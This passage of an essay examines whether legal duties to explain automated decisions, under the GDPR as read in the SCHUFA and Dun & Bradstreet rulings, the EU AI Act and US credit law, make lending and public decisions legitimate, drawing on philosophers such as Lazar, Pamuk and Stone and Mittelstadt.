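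In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) largely ruled out the argument that a credit agency only calculates a score and the bank makes the decision. The score itself counts as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it, according to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox. But PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* points out that the judges did not assume that banks always do so. National courts decide case by case, so a lender whose staff really weigh other evidence may fall outside Article 22.

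The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) is the main case on what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, known as CK in the judgment, a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as a poor risk. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain. The agency went to court, claiming a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. The city of Vienna then declined to enforce the ruling, although the agency had still told CK only her score and that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

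There were also clear signs that the agency's information was false. It showed that CK had very good credit standing, but the profile behind the refusal rated her as unable to afford €10 a month. A clear explanation of the score she had received could therefore have failed to explain the refusal.

The CJEU held that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and must let the person understand which personal data the system used. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, and a system's complexity does not excuse the organisation from explaining it. For a credit profile, the judges suggested that telling people how far different data would have changed the result could be enough.

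This suggestion allows post-hoc methods. A lender could tell the refused applicant that low debt would have secured the loan. That alone might not be enough, though, because it omits the lender's use of the applicant's postcode.

The words "actually applied" require an explanation to have some faithfulness to the model as well as agree with its outputs. A surrogate that uses the parking permit could match the lender's postcode model for every real applicant, but an explanation based on it would describe a principle the lender did not apply. The judgment sets no measure of faithfulness and does not discuss approximations, so a national court would have to decide how much inaccuracy to tolerate.

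CK also wanted to check the explanation. An expert in the Austrian proceedings thought this would require the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. The CJEU did not give her a general right to all of this. People can see the personal data an organisation holds about them and check it for errors. If the organisation says that further information would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The CJEU also rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret.

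An authority or a judge can therefore compare the explanation with the model, but the applicant usually has to rely on them to make the comparison. This can take a long time. When the CJEU ruled in February 2025, CK had been trying for more than five years to enforce a decision in her favour.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds two provisions for high-risk systems, which include those used for credit assessment. Article 13 covers what the provider must tell the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Article 86 covers what the deployer must tell the person affected.

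Their start dates now differ. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The amendment postponed Article 13 from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit assessment and employment, as the National Law Review reports. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The amendment did not postpone Article 86. The remaining provisions that the EU had not postponed began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to a law firm's briefing, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

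In December 2026, Article 86 formally applies, but it is unclear who benefits from it. It covers only high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so a lender could argue that its model does not legally count as high-risk until December 2027. For high-risk systems already in use before that date, the amended Act applies to operators only if the systems' design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this means a lender could keep an older model for years without owing anyone an explanation under Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

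Where Article 86 applies, people can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The text in *Article 86*, on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, does not require the system to have decided alone, so it could help an applicant whose loan officer followed a recommendation and whom Article 22 of the GDPR might not cover. But the right applies only where EU law does not already provide one like it. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, has published an argument that its practical impact may be limited because the GDPR right overshadows it.

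Article 86 does not include the words "actually applied" or any other explicit standard of accuracy. A lender might satisfy it with a counterfactual, or with a general description of how staff use the score. In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues that the CJEU's reading of "meaningful" in the GDPR should also apply to Article 86. This interpretation is reasonable, but BEUC advocates for consumers and its position does not bind a court.

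BEUC wants the explanation to help people decide whether to complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. To decide, they would need to know whether a human supervised the system and whether its developers validated it and used suitable data. LIME and SHAP can't supply this information, because it concerns the organisation as well as the model. BEUC also wants deployers to explain decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons within a fixed time if they decline to explain one. It warns that without official guidelines the right could become "a purely formal obligation".

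Authorities are in a better position than applicants to check explanations. Under the amended Act, bodies that enforce fundamental rights can obtain documentation through the market surveillance authority, which can request it from the provider or deployer. An equality body could use this power to investigate a lender even if no applicant had noticed anything wrong with their explanation.

Article 13 requires providers to make a system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must be "concise, complete, correct and clear", as quoted in Holistic AI's *Article 13*. *Transparency and Provision of Information*, an engineering guide, lists explainability techniques among the ways to meet this duty, so a provider may well include SHAP values with its scores. Although the instructions must be correct, the provision does not specify how closely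 an attribution must match the model. A lender that buys such a system can at least submit altered applications and check whether the outputs change as the explanations suggest.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the US

American law has a narrower rule that is more exact about the reasons a lender must give. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give refused applicants the specific principal reasons for the refusal. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), issued by the federal consumer finance regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), sets out what this involves.

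A lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The reasons it gives must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and it must include every principal reason, even one that would puzzle the applicant, such as the age of their car. If none of the reasons on a standard form is right, the lender may not tick the closest one. However, it does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

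Feature attribution fits this rule well because it lists factors without describing how the model combines them. But a lender that used conditional SHAP could break the rule by citing the missing parking permit, a factor it had not scored. Marginal SHAP would avoid this mistake. Under the rule, a lender can still leave out the postcode by comparing the applicant with people who only just passed.

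In the circular, the CFPB said that the rule bars a lender from using a complex algorithm that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand its own model is no defence. In a footnote, it added that post-hoc explanations approximate the model, so lenders must be able to validate them, and that this might be impossible for some less interpretable models.

The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). The withdrawal did not repeal the statute or Regulation B, so lenders must still give accurate reasons. But they no longer have an official warning that they must validate a post-hoc explanation before relying on it.

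A credit applicant can sue over an inadequate notice, but cannot tell from the notice whether the model used the factors listed. Regulators and courts can demand more information. American courts have also said that the duty to explain decisions prevents discrimination, because lenders who know they must give reasons will avoid unlawful ones. This assumes that lenders know their own reasons, but a lender that learns them from an approximation of its model may not know that it is discriminating.

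### Counterfactuals that leave the black box closed

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell made the legal case for counterfactuals. They argued that an explanation should help people understand a decision, contest it and find out what to change to get a better result, and that none of this requires understanding the model's internal logic. A counterfactual is short, reveals little about trade secrets or other people's data, and does not force the organisation to replace its model. They proposed that organisations offer counterfactuals even where the GDPR does not require an explanation.

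The proposal predates the CJEU's similar suggestion to tell people how different data would have changed the result. This information also makes some errors easier to notice. If a lender says that an income of €30,000 instead of €20,000 would have secured the loan, an applicant who already earns €30,000 knows that the lender has the wrong figure.

Counterfactuals are less useful for contesting the way a lender decides. Wachter and colleagues accept that they do not provide the statistical evidence needed to assess a system for bias, and that they may not be enough where people need to understand how the system works. The applicant still cannot examine the model, so someone else has to inspect or test it.

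In *Slave to the Algorithm?*, Edwards and Veale (2017) doubt that even good individual explanations protect people, because most people lack the time, money and expertise to act on them. They compare this with online consent, where privacy notices give people formal control that they rarely use. Individual explanations also reveal little about discrimination against groups. Edwards and Veale put more hope in duties that do not depend on individuals, such as impact assessments before a system is used, certification and oversight by independent bodies.

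CK's case supports much of this. Even with help from a data protection authority and a ruling in her favour, she still had no adequate explanation of a refusal over €10 a month. But her persistence led to a judgment that applies throughout the EU, including to people who will never go to court. Enforcing an individual right can therefore affect many people, if someone has the means to do it.

On discrimination, lawyers have reached a conclusion similar to that of Edwards and Veale. Vale, El-Sharif and Ali examined whether post-hoc explanations could establish an initial case under EU non-discrimination law in *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) post-hoc explainability methods* (2022). They found that the methods are often useful but cannot guarantee their insights, so nobody should rely on them alone to ensure fairness. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act makes it easier to test outcomes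 directly, because it gives more providers and deployers exceptional permission to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

### Whether explanation duties have changed the models

SCHUFA changed its black-box score while duties to explain such models were growing. It announced the new score in April 2025, two months after the judgment in CK's case. PwC Legal says the old score used about 250 data attributes, while taz gives a much lower figure.

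The timing does not prove that the law caused the change. According to BIIA, a trade body for business information companies, SCHUFA's chief executive, Tanja Birkholz, began making its procedures more transparent shortly after taking office about five years earlier, before either CJEU ruling. Consumer advocates had also criticised the agency for years. Legal duties probably added to existing pressure, but this evidence does not show how much.

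The announcement did affect a later dispute about the old score. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that the judges found no plausible justification for SCHUFA's refusal to explain that score in detail. The agency had already voluntarily promised an interpretable score that people could calculate for themselves, which weakened its argument that the details of the old one had to remain secret.

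Evidence that lenders have stopped using models because they could not explain them is much harder to find. The CFPB's circular would have required lenders to do this in some cases, but the circular, which was the clearest official statement of that requirement, has been withdrawn. FICO prefers logistic regression and cites interpretability as one reason, which fits the idea that explanation duties favour simple models. The preference could also reflect habit, or the good performance of simple models on credit data. A convincing study would compare how lenders' models changed after a new explanation duty with how models changed at similar lenders that the duty did not cover.

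Rules that require explanations might also help organisations keep using black-box models. Chung and colleagues (2024), in *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argue that EU and US rules assume organisations can give meaningful explanations, which is questionable. They argue that even the best methods often produce wrong or incomplete accounts, so governance could become "box-ticking" in which legal thresholds replace scientific standards. Bhatt and colleagues' remark about checkboxes is consistent with this concern, but it comes from interviews about company practice and does not show that explanations reassured regulators or the public.

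The danger is probably greater under Article 86 than under the GDPR or Regulation B. The GDPR, as the CJEU reads it, and Regulation B both refer to what the organisation actually did, so a false explanation can break the law. Dun & Bradstreet's unsatisfactory explanation led to a judgment against it, although not to a quick remedy. Article 86 is less exactly worded and its scope is uncertain, so an organisation could more easily comply with a fluent explanation that nobody tests.

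Regulators could check the reasons in a sample of lenders' refusal letters by rerunning the lenders' models with each named factor changed. If changing a factor never changes the output, the model did not use that factor, whatever value an attribution method gave it. Regulators would also need to vary the factors the letters left out, since an accurate letter might still omit an important reason. Without a published test of this kind, it isn't known how often the reasons lenders give are the ones their models used.

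## Whether an explanation can make a decision legitimate

Explaining a decision means saying why it was made, while justifying it means showing that it was right, or at least acceptable. A lender could accurately tell every rejected applicant why the model's output led to a refusal, and some of the refusals could still be unjust. Legitimacy also depends on whether the lender was entitled to make the decision, and philosophers disagree about how much an explanation can contribute to legitimacy.

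### Explaining a decision and justifying it

In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) borrow a distinction from the philosophy of action. A motivating reason is what moved someone to act, while a normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of the act. In their example, John gives blood because he thinks he may have an infectious disease and knows the blood service will test for it. This explains what he did but does not justify it, since his doctor could have tested him without putting other people at risk.

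In lending, too, a decision can have a true explanation and still be unjustified. Suppose the lender truthfully tells the refused applicant that a favoured postcode would have secured the loan. If living there has no bearing on whether people repay, the refusal was unjustified. A decision can also be justified when nobody can follow how the model reached it, as when the model with a thousand trees refuses someone who defaulted on their last four loans. Anyone who reads the file can see good grounds for that refusal.

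Babic and colleagues conclude that people need a right to a justification rather than an explanation, and that they can trust a reliable and justifiable model even if nobody understands it. They argue that LIME and SHAP provide neither motivating nor justifying reasons. The methods are meant to reveal the model's motivating reasons but only approximate them, and an automatic approximation does not reliably track what matters morally. They compare justification to a legal appeal, in which an American appeal judge reviews the reasons in the trial judge's written opinion, not what actually motivated the trial judge, which might include a former prosecutor's bias towards the police.

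Babic and colleagues concede in a footnote that evidence of a bribe would be relevant to the appeal. This concedes a lot, because it means that motives matter whenever some motives would disqualify a decision. Their main example has the same difficulty. An algorithm ranks 100 patients for kidney transplants and puts all 50 white patients, who are in their fifties and in poor health, ahead of all 50 Black patients, who are in their twenties and in good health. Babic and colleagues find this hard to justify but suggest that someone might defend it if the order came from a random draw. A hospital that used this defence would have to show that it had drawn the order at random, which is a fact about how the decision was made. It would need strong evidence, since a random draw would produce this order about once in $10^{29}$ attempts.

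A decision is also harder to justify without an explanation when the case is borderline. The applicant with a 31% risk of default has no string of unpaid loans, so the main ground for refusal is the prediction itself. The lender would have to show that such predictions are reliable and that the model uses acceptable information. To show the latter, the lender needs some true account of what the model does, even if it leaves out much of the computation.

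Babic and colleagues want institutions to justify some outputs but not all. They see no need for justification in high-speed share trading, think it especially important when an institution distributes scarce medical care, and suggest that in many other cases people could apply for it. An institution that has to justify a decision puts a claim on record that others can challenge, and shows respect for the person who loses out. Babic and colleagues acknowledge that an institution could use justifications merely to placate people, as critics say of explanations.

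### What the public must be able to check

Lazar (2022) argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* that justifying power over other people by its good ends is not enough to make it permissible, because such power conflicts with their freedom and equality. Those who hold it must normally also follow proper procedures (procedural legitimacy) and have the right to exercise it (proper authority). Lazar bases this right on authorisation by the people.

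Lazar argues that both depend on publicity, meaning that any reasonably competent citizen must be able to find out whether the requirements are met. People cannot hold officials to account for breaches they cannot detect. Authorisation also resembles consent, which carries little weight if people do not know what they are consenting to. He imagines a town that uses a computer to pick 1,000 litter wardens at random, in secret and without keeping a record. When a warden orders a passer-by to pick something up, neither can establish that the warden has any authority, so the town has failed to confer it.

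Lazar thinks that publicity protects the whole community, so institutions owe explanations primarily to the community and only secondarily to the person affected. Institutions need not explain every decision as they make it, but they must be able to do so on request, and an account of the whole system may be enough. If publishing the details would help people game the system, the institution can explain it to the public's representatives instead.

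Lazar lists what such explanations have to establish. Post-hoc methods can supply only part of it, as the last column shows.

| What citizens need to check | What the institution has to disclose | What post-hoc methods can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| It applied the right rules | The rules, and how developers adapted them for the computer | Hints about the rules, but not where they came from |
| It used appropriate evidence | The data behind the model and the decision | Signs that a feature had an influence |
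| It treated like cases alike | Comparisons of people who differ only in something morally irrelevant, such as race | The comparisons, if someone can query the model |
| The decision was robust | Whether a small change in the data, or an equally accurate model, would have reversed it | The effect of small changes in the data |
| Somebody is accountable | What each person contributed to the outcome | Nothing |
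| The decision-maker had authority | A trail from the decision back to public authorisation | Nothing |

The Australian government's "Robodebt" system shows why the first row matters. It sent thousands of debt notices to people who had supposedly received too much in benefits. A class action revealed that the system relied on averaging their income, a rule that Lazar says it should not have applied. A feature attribution could have correctly identified income as the main reason for a debt without indicating to the recipient that the rule was improper.

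One objection is that a patient would choose a more effective drug over one that doctors can explain. Lazar agrees, but attributes this preference to three features of medicine: trials can measure whether a treatment works, patients have good reason to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients both want the patient to recover. Lending only partly shares these features, since a lender's interests conflict with those of the people it refuses.

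### Who is entitled to decide

Lazar's argument applies most directly to governments, which act in the public's name. He says much the same standards apply to private companies that govern on the public's behalf, such as platforms that enforce copyright law. Ordinary businesses only have the public's permission to operate. They must be able to show that they have it, but the full procedural standards may not apply to them. A private lender is probably in this group, so the argument gives its applicants weaker support than it gives people who claim benefits.

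Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, separate who may exercise power from how they exercise it and what they use it for. Someone might manage a friend's money better than the friend does, carefully and for the friend's benefit, and still have no right to take control of it. Stone and Mittelstadt therefore reject attempts to base the legitimacy of automated decisions on fairness, accuracy, efficiency or expertise. By the same reasoning, an explanation of how a model decides cannot show that its owner is entitled to use it on people.

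They do not think that every automated system needs fresh authorisation. A lender may already have its power from existing law. The difficulty arises when automation creates a new power relation, as when the company behind COMPAS gained influence over detention that had previously belonged to the state. Stone and Mittelstadt examine three possible grounds for such power:

- **Consent** has to be informed and voluntary. Explanations can help people become informed, but if every lender uses a similar model, an applicant who needs a loan has no real alternative. Poorer people usually have the fewest.
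- **Public reason** is John Rawls's requirement that people justify political power with reasons no reasonable person would reject. Rawls meant it for the basic structure of society. It is too general to determine, for example, how many harmless people a court may detain in order to prevent one crime.
- **Democratic authorisation** gives citizens equal influence over who holds power and within what limits. Legislatures and regulators can set those limits and leave technical decisions to experts, as they already do with insurers.

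Stone and Mittelstadt consider democratic authorisation the most promising of the three for consequential decisions, although real democracies give people unequal influence and so confer legitimacy only to a degree. Explanations help because a legislature cannot set sensible limits on a system it knows nothing about, but they do not replace the legislature's decision.

### A right to an explanation

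In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2021) starts from the individual's interests instead of the community's. People in hierarchical institutions that they cannot freely leave need informed self-advocacy, her term for the ability to represent their interests to decision-makers and to adapt their behaviour to the rules. Opacity threatens this ability. She concludes that people have a right to causal and normative explanations of the rules, and that institutions can provide them without too great a burden.

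This distinction fits the refused applicant well. A causal explanation would show that the lender uses debt and postcode, and a normative one would give the lender's justification for using them. A counterfactual about debt provides only part of the causal explanation.

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, doubts that opaque systems can provide the explanations such a right requires. Suppose a bank refuses a mortgage because the applicant lacks a long loan history. The history might matter because it indicates responsible borrowing, or only because it correlates with wealth, which would be less fair. The applicant can't tell which without knowing why loan history made a difference, and an opaque model's decision may have no such reason behind it. Taylor adds that a right to such explanations would subject companies to far more scrutiny than anyone applied to bank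 managers. She recommends judging automated systems by their outcomes, such as whether they consistently favour the rich.

However, the bank that chose the model and the data does have reasons. Taylor accepts that a system may have reasons "by proxy", but observes that companies often keep them secret. That is an argument for making companies disclose them. An individual applicant cannot tell from outcomes whether the lender used somebody else's debt by mistake. Taylor leaves open how well a focus on outcomes would protect individual autonomy.

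Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue more broadly that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, no such right exists. Among others, they argue against a right to have a specific bureaucratic decision explained. They accept that explanations can sometimes serve important purposes, so their conclusion is compatible with laws that require explanations. A legislature can impose a useful duty even if no moral right corresponds to it.

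### Whether people need to see inside the model

Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, challenges the assumption that black boxes pose a serious problem. Krishnan argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when people apply it to algorithms, so it is a poor tool for solving the problems that led them to ask for it. On this view, there are often better ways to solve those problems. A regulator that wants to prevent discrimination, for example, can compare approval rates for similar applicants without interpreting the model. The argument is strongest when someone can define the goal and test for it directly, and weaker for an applicant who suspects a mistake but does not yet know what to test.

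*Does Explainability Require Transparency?* (Esposito, 2023) treats explanation as a form of communication. Esposito draws on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who held that people communicate without access to each other's thoughts. When asked for an explanation, a speaker reformulates what they said or did in terms the listener can use. The explanation succeeds if the listener understands enough to respond, object or elaborate. It need not disclose the mechanism, so Esposito sees no reason why post-hoc explanations should use the same information as the model. She considers it a double standard to demand more from machines than from people.

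This account explains well what makes an explanation understandable, and it allows for follow-up questions, which a standard refusal letter does not. But an applicant can make a well-informed objection only if the explanation gives the real reason for the decision. An applicant who is told the reason was debt can object that the debt figure is wrong. If the lender actually refused them because of their postcode, they have understood the explanation but objected to the wrong thing. Barez and colleagues' reply on the double standard, that others can check a person's account against separate evidence, still applies. Esposito herself says that a successful explanation does not guarantee responsible use of the algorithm.

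*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) responds to John Danaher's argument that government by algorithms, or algocracy, could not be legitimate because its decisions would be opaque. According to the paper, opacity delegitimises power only because it leads to violations of the public's rights and of obligations to the public. This explains why few people mind that they cannot follow how a navigation app picks a route, although they would mind if a court used an equally opaque program to sentence defendants.

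The paper adds that algorithmic rulers may not be subject to these obligations, so the usual objections have less force against them. The lender, however, is an organisation run by people and has obligations of its own, so this conclusion does not help it. But the argument does narrow the complaint against the lender, because a critic has to name the right that the opacity violates, such as the right to correct false data or to challenge discrimination. The critic can then ask whether an explanation would restore that right.

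### Understanding a model and questioning those who run it

Critics also object that explainable AI diverts attention from the original problem. Stamboliev (2023) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal in *Proposing a Postcritical AI Literacy*. Between 2013 and 2019, the tax authorities used a self-learning algorithm to produce fraud risk profiles, which penalised people who were not Dutch or had a second nationality. Thousands of carers fell into poverty after false accusations, and the government resigned. Many scholars responded by calling for more explainable AI.

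Stamboliev thinks this response makes opacity look like a technical fault that experts can repair, and draws attention away from who decided to automate the search for fraud, who may explain or criticise the system, and what people accused of fraud can do. She objects to treating the algorithm as the only thing that needs explaining, but does not reject explainable AI or transparency. She wants the people affected to have a say in how institutions develop, use and explain such systems.

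In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk makes this critique more precise by comparing what different explanations let citizens do. She contrasts counterfactual explanations and technical transparency with her own proposal, system-level justification, in which officials publicly defend the system's goals, trade-offs and effects on society.

| Type of explanation | What citizens can do with it | Whom or what they come to depend on |
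|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | Try to get a better result for themselves | Whoever selects the suggested change |
| Technical transparency | Have experts look for errors and bias, and support appeals | Experts, often from the companies that build such systems |
| System-level justification | Challenge the policy and hold the people behind it responsible | An attentive public, and institutions that can impose sanctions |

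Pamuk accepts that a correct counterfactual helps people get what they want, but she argues that it also increases the institution's power over them, because they have to take the advice on trust. She imagines a child protection system that tells parents what to change to keep their child. The parents could hardly risk ignoring the advice, so they might have to move house or start medical treatment without being able to question why.

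Her example of an existing policy is "Catch and Revoke", which the US State Department announced in 2025. It uses AI to search foreign students' social media posts for support for terrorist groups, so that the government can revoke their visas. A counterfactual might tell a student which phrases would have been safer to delete, and this would teach other students to censor themselves. Technical transparency might produce a list of heavily weighted phrases that only experts could interpret. A system-level justification would have to state how officials defined support for terrorism, whose posts the developers used for training, and how many wrongful revocations the government would accept to avoid missing a real supporter.

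The strongest case for Pamuk's proposal comes from a much simpler algorithm. After Britain cancelled its school-leaving exams in 2020 because of the pandemic, the government calculated grades from each school's past results and each student's rank within the school. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. Students given a counterfactual explanation would have learned that they needed a higher rank. Instead, the government explained that it had wanted to limit grade inflation and keep the distribution of grades close to past averages, so people could trace the harm to those choices. Protests followed, and two senior officials resigned.

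Pamuk uses this case against Lazar, arguing that the algorithm was properly authorised, followed rules and did not discriminate on any legally protected ground. But Lazar's standard is broader than the law. It forbids distinctions based on any morally irrelevant feature, and school size is plausibly one. Lazar also wants institutions to disclose the value judgements in a system's design. His position is therefore closer to Pamuk's than she suggests, although she puts more weight on citizens setting the standards. Students had evidence of the problem before anyone justified the system, because they could compare their results with their expected grades. The case does not show how much the official justification added to that evidence.

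Publishing information about a model can leave the political question of its legitimacy unresolved if officials do not also defend the model in public. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania published a great deal about its tool for estimating the risk to children referred to its child protection service. Researchers used the material to study racial bias and reached conflicting conclusions. Pamuk notes that county officials never defended the tool's trade-offs in a forum that could reach the families most affected.

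### What it takes to contest a decision

Contesting a decision differs from seeking recourse, though both aim to reverse it. Freiesleben and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, point out that someone who seeks recourse treats the decision as correct, while someone who contests it thinks it is wrong. A counterfactual such as "with low debt you would have been approved" suits recourse. To contest the refusal, the applicant has to show that the lender should have decided differently on the facts as they were, and the counterfactual provides no standard for judging this. Freiesleben and colleagues cite Selbst and Barocas, who argue that explanations support a challenge only when people combine them with their own intuitions about what makes sense.

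Even a perfect explanation of the model would not reveal some errors. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* notes that a wrong decision can originate outside the model's internal logic, as with a false entry in the applicant's file. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) adds that nobody can contest a rule, an input or an authority that the institution never recorded. It also reports Henin and Le Métayer's view that algorithmic decisions must be justifiable and contestable to be legitimate, and that explainability is not enough. A good record makes it possible to challenge a decision, but it does not create a right to do so or a procedure for doing it.

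Leonelli goes further, claiming that post-hoc explanations cannot support genuine contestation because they have no formal relationship to the reasoning that produced the output. This is too strong. A counterfactual that someone has checked by running the model can show that the lender has the wrong income on file, which is enough to contest the refusal. The claim is more convincing for a surrogate that nobody has tested on the applicant's case.

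Most of these criticisms apply to explanation offered alone, rather than to explanation itself. A lender could do everything else the critics ask by letting applicants see their files, publishing its rules and the reasons for them, submitting to independent audits and hearing appeals. Applicants would still benefit from a true explanation of an individual refusal, because without one they would find it harder to know what to appeal against.

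Even in this favourable case, a false explanation would do harm, because it would direct the appeal at something that had not affected the decision. Pamuk's worry about counterfactuals would also remain if the advice were true but intrusive, since applicants who needed the loan would still have to rearrange their lives to suit the lender. Audits and accurate records help guard against false explanations, but intrusive advice calls for limits on what a lender may ask of people.

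Even a true explanation may achieve little if the lender offers nothing else. An applicant who learns that high debt caused the refusal, and can prove that the debt belongs to someone else, still needs a person at the lender with the authority to correct the file and reconsider the loan.
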